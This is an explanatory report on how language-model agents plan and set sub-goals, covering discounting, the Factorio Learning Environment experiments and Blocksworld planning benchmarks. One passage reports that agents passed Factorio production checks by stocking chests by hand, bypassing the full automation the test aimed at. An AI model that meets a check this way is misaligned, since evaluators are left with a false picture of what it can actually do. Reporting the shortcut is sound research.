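# Planning and sub-goal setting in open-ended language-model agents

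## What it means for an agent to set its own sub-goals

A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and sees the result. Companies and researchers use such agents to repair software, fill in web forms, search the literature and play video games. Many of these jobs have a definite end, such as passing a set of software tests, but others do not. An agent told to "build the largest factory possible" must work out for itself what to do first, what purpose that serves, and when to abandon it.

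An agent's sub-goals are the intermediate aims it pursues on the way to a larger one. Early agents often chose small tasks that brought immediate rewards but did not advance the larger goal, though in the factory-building game Factorio some of the same models did better with a definite target. Researchers disagree about the cause, partly because they use the word "planning" for several different things.

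### The loop and the harness

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop between agent and environment in the notation of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. At step t, the environment (a website, a game, a code repository) is in a state the agent cannot fully see. The agent receives an observation and adds it to the history of its past observations, actions and rewards. A policy then uses that history to assign a probability to each possible action. After the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward rₜ, a number that may be zero for nearly the whole run. In a language-model agent, the model is the policy and the action is text, such as a command or a tool call.

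A model by itself only produces text, so other software has to run the commands it writes and feed back the results. This software, called the harness, also supplies the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the part that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, and "scaffold" for the instructions and tools the model works from. Here "harness" covers both.

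A test of an agent always tests the model and its harness together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness, more than the model, often limits the length of task an agent can finish. It lists separating the effects of the two as an unsolved measurement problem. A poor score with a minimal harness is therefore weak evidence about what the model can plan.

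### From one goal to several

The usual way to make a large goal manageable is to divide it. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, describes how a model does this. The model takes a goal g and a description of the environment and returns a list of sub-goals, numbered here g₁ to g_K. It then works out a sequence of actions for each sub-goal and pursues the sub-goals in turn.

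Jung and Jung (2026), in *SGG-ReflAct*, built a harness that does this in a very plain way. Before the agent touches the environment, a single call to the model produces four sub-goals, in the order that the environment's prerequisites demand. Each one states what to achieve and leaves open how. At every later step the model names the sub-goal it is working on, writes one sentence on where it stands, and acts. The content of the list turned out to matter a good deal. Sub-goals that only restated the main goal could make the agent worse than it was without them, while lists that named the necessary operations helped. (The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024.)

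The list can also be used to measure progress. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) treats the sub-goals as a checklist and uses the fraction completed as a progress score. One of its web tasks is to find where in Pennsylvania a production crew filmed "The Chair". The sub-goals are to find the right Wikipedia page, which identifies a college, and then to look up that college on a map. In test runs, the score separated successes from failures fairly well (0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a checklist is a guess at how to complete a task, and there may be other ways to do it. About 40 per cent of the successful runs had skipped at least one item, and about a fifth of the runs that completed every item still failed.

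Some sub-goals leave no such freedom. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a small grid world in which a locked door blocks the way and the agent must fetch a key first. The agent did this reliably. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the useless key still influenced the agent's route.

Building the largest possible factory is unlike the locked door example because many first moves are workable and hardly any are required. Some of these moves yield more over the whole run than others. A sub-goal is short-sighted if it brings an early gain but yields less over the whole run than an alternative that was available at the time.

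### Four abilities under one word

Definitions of planning tend to start after the most open-ended decision has been made. Huang and colleagues treat the goal as an input: somebody supplies g, and planning is the production of actions that reach it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems with several cooperating agents, likewise defines planning as turning a high-level goal into an ordered set of executable actions. An agent that sets its own sub-goals needs more than that. In the factory case it needs to

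1. choose an objective, for example more electricity before more iron;
2. work out the steps, meaning which parts to make, in what order, and where to put them;
3. carry the steps out, with commands that run and machines that connect;
4. revise, which may mean noticing that the generator has no fuel, or giving up on electricity altogether.

An agent can be good at solving tasks but bad at choosing them. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) added a step to an ordinary agent loop in which the model writes its own task before solving it. They report that the agent solved these tasks very well but chose them badly, with a good deal of repetition. The model was small (Qwen3-4B) and the observations were qualitative, so they provide little evidence of how often this gap occurs in stronger models.

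An engineer at Anthropic reported similar behavior from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a harness for building whole applications. One instance of Claude, the planner, expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a second wrote the code, and a third tested it. With no planner, the coding instance started building without a specification and produced an application with fewer features. The planner was also Claude, so the model could write an ambitious specification, but the coding instance did not do so unprompted. This finding rests on one engineer's judgement of their own builds, without a controlled comparison.

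Planning ahead and revising along the way can partly substitute for each other, so an agent that revises well can manage with less foresight. Huang and colleagues contrast agents that divide the whole task at the start with agents that settle one or two sub-tasks at a time. A plan made at the start stays close to the original goal, but a single error can make it fail if the agent can't adjust it. Agents that decide as they go handle errors better but are more likely to drift from the goal over a long run. Chen and colleagues suggest that the better choice depends on how predictable the environment is. They also cite an experiment on data-handling tasks in which making a full plan and replanning only on demand was as accurate as step-by-step planning, while the model processed only a third to a half as much text.

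This makes failures hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues classified the failed runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Google's smaller Gemma model, all 2025 models, on a set of web tasks. The largest class was "get stuck midway", at roughly 42 to 49 per cent depending on the model, which they take as a sign of poor long-term planning. But they assigned runs to this class when the agent's last few actions were identical or a short sequence of actions recurred. An agent that clicks the same unresponsive button ten times has failed to revise its plan, however good the original plan was. And since each task stated exactly what to find or do, we can't tell from these runs how well the models choose objectives.

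### How much the instruction settles

Whether an agent has to choose its objective depends on the instruction. Most experiments on the subject fall into three settings. This division is specific to this reference, and the example of a garden will illustrate it.

In the set-target setting, the agent has a specific target that someone can check, such as "grow twenty kilos of tomatoes by September." In the score-only setting, the agent knows which quantity to increase, but nobody has told it what to do or when it is done. For example, a gardener told to "get as much food out of this garden as you can" has to decide between sowing radishes today and spending a month on a greenhouse. In the no-set-goal setting, the aim is vague, unstated or absent. A gardener told only that "the garden is yours" must first decide whether to grow food at all.

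The guided–unguided gap is the difference between an agent's performance in the set-target setting and its performance in the other two. Most published scores can't be used to measure this gap, because most tests cover only the set-target setting. In the Anthropic guide, a task is a test with defined inputs and success criteria, and two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed. Chen and colleagues also define a task as having a checkable end, although one of their examples, reducing a system's error rate on a test, has no natural stopping point and would be classed as score-only in this report.

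A harness can give an agent a set target even when the user's request is loose. In the Anthropic engineer's trial with the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the user asked in one sentence for a program for making retro video games. The planner turned this into sixteen features over ten rounds of work, and before each round the coding and testing instances agreed on what "done" would mean. One round had 27 test criteria.

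### Early pay-offs and late ones

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to compare a reward now with a reward later. It adds up the rewards of a run after shrinking each one according to how long it takes to arrive:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

G is the discounted return, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value at γ = 0.99, but less than 0.01 per cent at γ = 0.9. *POMRL* (2022), a theoretical paper on learning to plan, uses the common rule of thumb that the effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. An agent can get much the same effect more crudely by adding up rewards for a fixed number of steps and ignoring the rest.

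An agent's choice of sub-goal can greatly affect how much it produces, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent can either craft goods by hand, which yields 10 units a step from the start, or build a machine, which takes 100 steps without any output and then yields 30 units a step. After T ≥ 100 steps, crafting has produced 10T units and the machine 30(T − 100). The totals are equal at T = 150, and the machine stays ahead after that.

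| What the agent counts | Crafting | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| The first 120 steps | 1,200 | 600 |
| The first 150 steps | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| All 5,000 steps | 50,000 | 147,000 |
| All 5,000 steps, γ = 0.98 | 500 | 199 |
| All 5,000 steps, γ = 0.995 | 2,000 | 3,635 |

An agent that looks 120 steps ahead calculates that crafting will yield twice as much as building the machine. If the run lasts 5,000 steps, choosing crafting means giving up nearly two thirds of what it could have had. If the agent repeats the same 120-step calculation at every step, it will get the same answer every time and never build the machine. With discounting over a long run, building the machine is better only if 30γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 10, which requires a γ above about 0.989, so a very small difference in γ can reverse the decision.

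The horizon of a task is how far ahead an action's consequences matter to that task. This differs from the "time horizon" reported by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's figure doesn't measure whether an agent would choose an action for its later consequences.

A language model also has no γ that someone could look up while it runs. Developers may use a discount factor in training, but for a finished agent, γ only describes the choices it makes. An agent that crafts by hand for 5,000 steps behaves as if its γ were low, but the reason could equally be that it never thought of building the machine, or that it tried and failed.

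### When the early pay-off is the right choice

Crafting produces more in a run of fewer than 150 steps, so an agent that does not know the run's length has to gamble. Crafting can also be the better choice if the run might end early. If the run has a constant chance h of ending at each step, a reward t steps away arrives with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1 − h. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains this correspondence and shows that an agent unsure of the size of the risk should use a different discount curve. In the example, a risk of about 1.1 per cent a step is enough to make crafting the better choice, however long the run could last.

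The build may also fail. If the agent discovers at step 100 that its machine does not work and goes back to crafting, it has lost 1,000 units. Over 5,000 steps, the possible gain is large enough to justify the attempt if the chance of success is just above 1 per cent. Over 200 steps, the chance has to be better than even. An agent that builds badly therefore has some reason to avoid building, but that reason is weak when the run is long, unless failure also harms the rest of the run.

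An agent may also have good reason to plan only a short way ahead when it doesn't know its environment well. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that an agent planning with an inaccurate model does better with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate it, and that the best discount factor rises as the model becomes more accurate. The result comes from classical reinforcement learning and predates language-model agents. Still, it suggests that planning a short way ahead is reasonable in the first hour of an unfamiliar game, but would be a fault once the agent has learned how the game's machines work.

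### Four views of the weakness

The observation that an agent kept on crafting is consistent with four main views. The first is that models cannot plan far ahead, so even with a clear goal, the agent does not follow consequences over enough steps for the machine to look worthwhile. The second is that models can work out a long plan when given a goal, but choose poor goals for themselves. The third is that models make sensible plans but carry them out badly, because actions fail, errors accumulate and the agent does not recover. The fourth is that the weakness, whatever its cause, belongs mostly to older models and is disappearing as newer ones replace them.

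## The Factorio experiment: the same models with and without a set target

The view that models choose poor goals for themselves draws on an experiment with the computer game Factorio. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) told six language models to produce a named item at a stated rate in some runs and to "build the largest factory possible" in others. DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini 2 built small automatic factories when they had a target, but rarely tried to when they didn't. The researchers took this as a sign that the two models were weaker at setting objectives than at playing the game.

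The March 2025 version of the paper has 24 tasks with a set target, and all scores for the original six models come from that version. The version Hopkins and colleagues presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has 33 such tasks, and its abstract draws much the same conclusions.

### The game and the interface

A Factorio player starts on a map with ore, coal, stone, water and oil, and at first does everything by hand, then gradually automates the work. Drills mine the ore, furnaces smelt it into metal plates, assembling machines turn the plates into parts, and belts and mechanical arms carry goods between machines. Making even an early product such as the electronic circuit at about 15 a minute takes more than ten machines, and one misaligned machine can stop the whole factory.

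The player unlocks better machines through research, which uses up "science packs" that the player must first manufacture. Each tier of research takes roughly twice the resources of the one before. The rocket silo, near the end of the game, takes 300 times the resources of early automation research. So the player must repeatedly choose between crafting now and investing for later, and investing isn't always right. Hopkins and colleagues note that stone furnaces, which take fewer resources to build, give a better return than steel ones until the player has researched faster belts.

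The agents played by writing Python programs, with no screen or mouse. A game server ran each program and returned whatever it printed, along with any error messages, and the agent then wrote the next one. The researchers supplied 23 core commands, ten for observing and thirteen for acting. A simple program might find the nearest iron ore, place a drill there, put a chest where the drill drops its ore, and check that the drill is running. An agent saw only what it asked to see, and that information went out of date as the factory kept working. It could keep variables and functions from one program to the next, so it could reuse code that had worked.

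### The production score

The main measure was the production score, which comes from Factorio's own accounting system. The score at time t is

PS(t) = Σ V(i) × (Pᵢ(t) − Cᵢ(t))

where Pᵢ(t) is the amount of item i that the player has produced up to time t, Cᵢ(t) is the amount used up, and V(i) is the item's value. Raw materials have fixed prices, such as 3.1 for iron ore and 3.6 for copper ore. The value of a manufactured item comes from its cheapest recipe:

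V(i) = K × 1.025ⁿ⁻² + ln(e + 1) × √K

Here K is the total value of the ingredients, n is the number of different ingredients and e is the energy the recipe needs. A recipe with five ingredients earns a bonus of about 8 per cent on its materials, and these bonuses build up along a production chain. In one of Claude's factories, the raw materials were worth 224 points and the plastic bars made from them were worth 352.

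An item counts the same toward the score at step 10 as at step 4,990. But the formula subtracts whatever the factory uses up, so science packs used for research add nothing to the score, and research lowers it until better machines make up the loss. By contrast, each wooden chest made by hand should raise the score a little at once, because a finished item is usually worth more than its ingredients.

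The researchers also counted milestones, which an agent reached by making a kind of item for the first time or by researching a technology. They did not train the models on either measure.

### Lab-play and open-play

Hopkins and colleagues call the runs with a target "lab-play" and the runs without one "open-play". The two differ in much more than the instruction. Open-play also starts with no inventory and has sparser resources, according to the Factorio Learning Environment project, which maintains the software.

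| | Lab-play | Open-play |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Produce a named item at a stated rate | "Build the largest factory possible" |
| Map | Laboratory with resources close by | Generated world, effectively unbounded |
| Starting inventory | 50 electric drills, 10 assembling machines, 500 belts and much else | None |
| Technology | All unlocked | The agent must research it |
| Length of a run | 128 calls | 5,000 steps |
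| Number of runs | 4 per task, 24 tasks | 8 per model |
| Measure | Share of runs that reach the target | Median production score, milestones |

In lab-play, the agent had a set target of 16 units of a solid item, or 250 units of a fluid, in 60 seconds of game time. After each step, the software let the factory run for 60 seconds without the agent's involvement and measured its output, so an agent could not pass by crafting 16 items itself. The agent passed if it met the target in any one of these checks.

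Open-play is close to a score-only setting, except that the instruction was to build the "largest" factory, while the researchers scored the value of the factory's output. An agent that took "largest" to mean the most buildings would have followed the instruction but scored badly.

### Results with a target

| Model | Lab-play success |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 15.1% |
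| Gemini 2 | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% |

Each model had 96 lab-play runs, so Claude succeeded in about 21, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2 differed by three or four successful runs. (Khan, one of the three authors, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) Claude completed 7 of the 24 tasks. Its best factories had up to four sections and more than ten machines. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini built factories with up to three sections, and the two weakest models built only one section.

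These scores are low, given that the agents were told exactly what to build and already had the machines they needed. The tasks ranged from mining iron ore, which takes two machines at most, to making a late-game science pack, which takes nearly a hundred, and success fell steadily as the recipes became more complex. Agents placed machines on top of each other or left no room for belts. On the harder tasks, they often made quick progress and then stalled, or went backwards by breaking a working part of the factory. Hopkins and colleagues attribute much of this to poor spatial reasoning.

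When they had a target, DeepSeek and Gemini could build factories only in the sense that they passed some of the easier tasks. This doesn't show that either model could reliably plan a large factory once told which one to build.

### Results without a target

In open-play, Claude had the highest median production score, 293,206, compared with 54,998 for Llama, the only other model whose median the paper's text gives as a number. Llama made or researched nearly as many different things as Claude, reaching 26 milestones to Claude's 28. But its production was smaller in scale, and it never developed a production line of more than three machines.

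In one example of a short-sighted sub-goal, Gemini 2 made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 steps. Some agents kept starting small separate factories when they could have enlarged the one they had. Only Claude put much into research. Hopkins and colleagues do not count how often any of this happened, though, and 100 steps is 2 per cent of a run, so the chests can't account for a low score.

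Other runs failed for reasons that had little to do with the agents' objectives. From step 120 of one run, GPT-4o misused the same command for 78 steps in a row and got the same error message each time. GPT-4o-mini searched for coal and stone, found neither, and concluded that the map had no resources. It asked for a reset, then repeated the request 234 times before the run ended.

The scores also depend on how much game time an agent's steps take. A run ends after 5,000 steps, but a working factory produces goods as the game clock runs, and one command lets the agent wait for up to 15 seconds. An agent that waits more can produce more in the same number of steps. The researchers plotted elapsed game time beside the final scores but did not adjust the scores for it.

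### Did Claude's research pay off?

Claude built and powered a laboratory, made science packs and eventually unlocked the electric mining drill. It began using the drills around step 3,000, and its iron plate production rose. Hopkins and colleagues report that Claude's production score then grew from about 200,000 to 300,000, and conclude that agents that invest in technology score much higher.

The growth in the score is limited evidence that the factory improved, because the score is a running total and rises even when production is constant. If Claude had kept up its average rate from the first 3,000 steps (about 67 points a step), it would have finished with roughly 333,000, more than its actual score. Output may have been flat just before the new drills were added and jumped just after, but two round figures aren't enough to tell. The rise in iron-plate production is better evidence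 because it directly followed the new drills.

We also don't know what Claude would have scored without research, because the paper doesn't report a run with research switched off. According to the results section, Claude was the only model that consistently invested in research, although the introduction says GPT-4o invested heavily too. Claude was also the best model in lab-play, where research played no part, so its lead in open-play could come from research, from building better factories, or from both.

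### Does the comparison show weak objective-setting?

DeepSeek and Gemini could both build early-game automation in lab-play, but in open-play they rarely attempted it and produced few complex items. The researchers infer that the models had the ability but lacked the right objective.

The word "attempted" matters because trying to build factories and failing would have suggested poor execution. An agent that crafts 300 chests has done what it set out to do, but it chose a poor goal. The error rates also suggest that execution was not the problem. About 25 per cent of DeepSeek's programs and 17 per cent of Gemini's failed, against 51 per cent of Claude's. But an agent that sticks to easy jobs will make fewer errors, and the paper does not state which setting these rates come from.

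The difference in starting conditions is a serious problem for this comparison. A lab-play agent begins with fifty electric drills, while Claude, the best player, needed about 3,000 steps of open-play to start using its first ones. An open-play agent has to gather materials by hand, craft its first machines and find suitable ground before it can build anything like a lab-play factory. Lab-play doesn't test these skills, so success there doesn't prove that a model could do the same from nothing. The lab-play inventory is also something of a hint, because an agent that starts with a boiler, a steam engine and 500 electricity poles needs little foresight to think of electric power.

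Besides giving the agent an objective, a set target may help it work out how much to build. In lab-play, the evaluator can check exactly when the factory works, and the agent can use the required rate to calculate how many drills and furnaces it needs. It can't do this calculation when the goal is to "build the largest factory possible". An agent might choose a good objective, such as more iron plates, and still build too little because it has no figure to work towards.

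Open-play runs are also much longer, at 5,000 steps compared with 128 calls in lab-play, and agents were already breaking their own factories within those 128 calls. Over a run about forty times as long, the same rate of damage could keep a factory small even if every objective were sensible. Lab-play counts a run as a success if the factory reaches its target once, even if the agent wrecks it a step later, while in open-play every later step without production lowers the final score.

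It is unclear how many decisions those 5,000 steps involved. The paper describes a step as one submission to the game server, and a single program can contain many commands to the server. One table, labelled as open-play in its caption, lists between 2,480 and 3,836 programs for each of four models. If that covers all eight runs, each run had only about 300 to 480 programs. The token counts fit this reading. Claude processed 151 million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in open-play, or about 46,000 per program. If every step in the eight runs had been a separate program, there would have been 40,000 programs with fewer than 4,000 tokens each, too few even for the list of commands included in every prompt. Gemini's 100 steps of chest-making may therefore have involved only about ten decisions.

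### What the harness encouraged

The harness may have pushed agents towards short-sighted sub-goals. At each turn the researchers asked the agent to identify the most useful next step and write a program for it. In their published system prompt, which is for lab-play, they asked for a next step "of reasonable size" and recommended small programs with a single purpose. Making another batch of chests fits that request, but setting up steel production fits it only as part of a larger plan the agent already has.

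In the same prompt, the researchers also told the agent to think about long-term objectives, break them into manageable steps and advance towards more complex automation. But they did not require it to write down a plan, keep it, or compare one objective with another. The prompt also doesn't state how long the run will last. If the open-play prompt also left this out, the agents had to guess whether the run would last long enough for them to benefit from an investment.

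Memory is a bigger worry, because the harness kept only the last 32 steps in full and compressed everything older into a summary of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Lab-play runs were short and their target stayed in the instructions, but in open-play the summary had to cover nearly the whole history of the factory, including where everything stood, what had gone wrong, and what the agent had meant to do next. If an agent planned at step 500 to build a laboratory and the summary dropped the plan, at step 600 it would look like an agent that had never thought of research. Forgetting the old factory would also be a natural reason to start a new small one. The agent could in principle have stored notes in its Python variables, but it would have had to remember to read them.

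This doesn't explain why Claude did better, since all six models used the same harness. Claude may have written better summaries or needed them less.

### The missing comparisons

Hopkins and colleagues ran no comparable human baseline. They mention that the three of them, who had built the environment, outperformed the agents in open-play in the same amount of game time, but they give no scores. They are unsure whether a person restricted to the Python commands could reach the end of the game in a reasonable time. They did confirm that all the lab-play tasks are possible, and that each step towards launching a rocket can follow from the one before.

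The two models at issue, DeepSeek and Gemini, also have the least data. The tables of open-play costs, program counts and the dates on which the researchers used each model cover Claude, GPT-4o, Llama and GPT-4o-mini, but not these two. The claim that they set objectives poorly rests on a chart of the items each model produced and on the researchers' reading of the runs.

The experiment changed nearly everything along with the instruction, so separating the effect of the target from the effect of the world would take two more sets of runs. One would put agents in the laboratory, with all its machines, and tell them only to produce as much as possible. The other would start them on the open map with nothing and ask for 16 iron gear wheels a minute. If Gemini made chests in the first set and built factories in the second, the missing target would be the likely cause of the original difference.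 If it did the reverse, the likely cause would be the missing machines.

The runs show that two models that could automate when given machines rarely tried to when they started from scratch. Poor objectives would produce that result, but so would difficulty getting started without machines or forgetting a plan.

### Later versions: better building, with shortcuts

In May 2025 the project released version 0.2 of the software. Factorio Learning Environment's *Multi-Agent Factorio* (2025) gives lab-play success rates of 29.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Its figures for Llama and GPT-4o-mini are about a point lower than the paper's, with no explanation.)

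The team also let the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet undo its mistakes. When a program caused an error, the harness restored the game to its state before the program ran, and the agent wrote an improved version. This continued until a program ran without errors or the agent ran out of attempts. Success rose from 21.9 to 28.1 per cent, nearly as high as the newer model's. The targets were the same, so better objectives can't explain the gain. Some of the earlier failures came from trouble recovering from half-finished programs rather than an inability to build, although the agent also benefited from extra attempts and a memory free of failed code.

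Version 0.3.0 tested the strongest models of September 2025, among them Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, again only in lab-play. Factorio Learning Environment reports substantial improvement and the first successes in the harder half of the tasks. The new results aren't directly comparable with the original paper's 21.9 per cent. The runs lasted 64 steps, and the harness kept one continuous history that the agent summarised only when space ran short. A task also counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, so an agent with a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt had about an 83 per cent chance of getting credit for it.

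Many of the successful agents carried materials between machines by hand instead of fully automating their factories. They stored materials in chests so that the last machine had enough to work with during the 60-second check. An iron gear wheel takes two iron plates, so 32 plates in a chest are enough for the 16 gears needed to pass. The team describes this approach as a local optimum that lets agents avoid the harder work of full automation, and suggests that higher targets would make the approach impossible.

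Filling a chest by hand in lab-play differs from the short-sightedness seen with the wooden chests, because a lab-play agent gets nothing for a factory that runs for hours. The shortcut may be the best way to meet its target. In open-play it would be short-sighted, because production would stop as soon as the chest was empty. The September results therefore show that an agent with a set target can reach the stated rate without building what the researchers had in mind. They don't show whether the agent would choose full automation if the run rewarded it.

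The newer models still made many execution errors, which occurred in between 23 per cent (Claude Opus 4.1) and 41 per cent (Grok 4) of steps. Nearly all of Opus 4.1's errors came from misjudging the state of the game rather than from faulty code. Grok 4 often got stuck repeating failed repairs, while GPT-5 recovered well. The team still called frontier models "shockingly bad at playing Factorio" by human standards.

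Neither release includes open-play scores, and nobody appears to have published any for the September 2025 models or for a 2026 model. The project livestreams Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, playing the game, but it gives no score from the stream that can be compared with the 2025 medians.

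## The view that models cannot plan far ahead

Hopkins and colleagues blamed poor objectives for the small factories in open-play, but even their best model failed most of its lab-play runs, where it had a target. Both results could occur because the models can't work out a long sequence of actions, regardless of who chooses the goal. If so, models should also do poorly on tests that specify the goal completely, and do worse as the plan gets longer.

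Tests from 2023 and 2024 fit this prediction well. Newer models have overturned the best-known results, though they still do worse on some problems where an early mistake is hard to undo.

### The argument

The best-known version of this view comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) divide planning into two parts. A planner has to know which actions exist, what each one requires and what it changes. It also has to assemble those actions into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. The group accepts that language models are a rich source of knowledge about actions, but argues that they can't assemble the sequence by themselves.

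To plan reliably, a planner predicts what each action would do, follows the consequences and compares the alternatives. That can take a great deal of computation, yet a model spends about the same time on each token however hard the question is. A computer can work on some logic questions forever without finishing, but a model asked for a yes or no will answer them just as fast as any other. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the model isn't working out the answer, and think it instead does "approximate retrieval", producing something that resembles the plans in its training text.

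A retrieved plan can still be good if the problem is familiar or its steps hardly interact. For example, a model can list the venue, caterer and invitations for a wedding in a sensible order, and the list looks complete because nobody tries to execute it exactly as written. Similarly, an agent might have learned from players' guides that electric drills are better than mining by hand, but never work out whether they are worth thousands of steps of preparation.

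They also doubt that a model can catch its own mistakes. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and finished with a wrong one.

The point about computing time applies to a single token, though, and a model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. Kambhampati and colleagues reply in a footnote that prompting or training a model to work step by step changes the original problem. They had also found that step-by-step prompts did little to help the models of the time. But later in 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning model" trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a longer one when the problem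 needs it.

### A problem with blocks

Much of the evidence comes from Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research. A hand moves blocks around a table one at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose C sits on A, B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The right order is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Putting A on B straight after moving C is a small example of a short-sighted sub-goal, because it completes half the goal but A has to come off again before the hand can move B onto C.

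Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, a formal language that lists what each action requires and changes. A problem has a starting state s₀ and a goal g, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end. If Γ(s₀, a) is the state that results from carrying out the sequence of actions a, the plan is valid when that state contains every fact in g. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measure a problem's difficulty by the length of its shortest valid plan:

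n* = min { |a| : g ⊆ Γ(s₀, a) }

For the three-block tower, n* is 6, because lifting a block and putting it down count as separate actions. A program can check any proposed plan, so the score doesn't depend on human judgment.

Finding the shortest plan for a blocks problem can take a lot of searching. Three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements, and ten blocks in about 59 million. Finding some valid plan is much easier, because it always works to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. A model can therefore produce a very long valid plan without looking far ahead.

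### PlanBench and the disguised names

Kambhampati's group built the PlanBench test suite in 2023. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 steps. A second set, Mystery Blocksworld, contains the same problems but replaces the familiar names of actions and conditions with other words. The logic is unchanged, so an ordinary planning program solves both sets equally well, but a model that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks no longer has the wording that would prompt its recall.

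Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, report these scores for models that saw no worked example:

| Model | Familiar names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Even with a worked example, no model before o1 solved even 5 per cent of the disguised problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) treats this as evidence that the earlier models were retrieving plans. But strange names also make a problem harder to read, so a model could score lower even if it planned just as well.

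Debnath and colleagues ran a more controlled version in October 2026 with an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B. They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names with meaningless tokens. The model solved 27 problems (67.5 per cent) with the original names and 16 (40 per cent) with all of them replaced. Renaming didn't change the length of the shortest plan, so the names must have caused the drop. They don't explain all of the failures, since the model missed 13 problems with the original names. Some of the extra failures may be vocabulary mistakes, because a plan also failed if it used an action name that wasn't on the new list.

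The o1-preview results were a large advance, but Valmeekam and colleagues found two weaknesses. When they replaced the names with random strings, the score fell to 37.3 per cent. They also tested o1-preview on 110 harder problems with familiar names, 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. It solved only 23.6 per cent of these, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 steps. The second result was direct evidence that a model couldn't plan far ahead, because the goal was explicit, the words were familiar, and the main change was that the problems were bigger and the plans longer.

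A constant error rate per step would not explain such a steep drop, even though longer plans give a model more chances to make a mistake and one wrong action makes the whole plan fail. If the easier problems took eight steps on average, a score of 97.8 per cent means the model got each step right about 99.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, it should have solved about 92 per cent of 30-step problems. Either the steps became harder or the model lost track of the blocks as the plan grew.

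o1-preview could repair most of its faulty plans when it was told what was wrong with them. Valmeekam and colleagues connected the model to a program that checked each plan and returned the errors, and within seven rounds the combined system had solved 98.2 per cent of the harder problems. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the same arrangement raised the score from 12.7 to 43.6 per cent. The model had extra attempts as well as feedback, so the gain isn't all due to better planning. But agents usually get some feedback too, although Factorio gives no error message when a different factory would have produced more.

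Recognising that no plan exists was harder for o1-preview. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal, the model identified 27 as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. They concluded that its gains were neither general nor robust.

### Reasoning models reach the level of planning programs

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), a later comparison, reverses much of that conclusion. It uses 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, which include Blocksworld, Sokoban, delivering packages, running a lift and coordinating planetary rovers. Many of the problems are far larger than any in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, while the planning programs had 30 minutes on one processor core. The newest model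 tested is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026.

| Model or planning program | Solved, familiar names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a widely used planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

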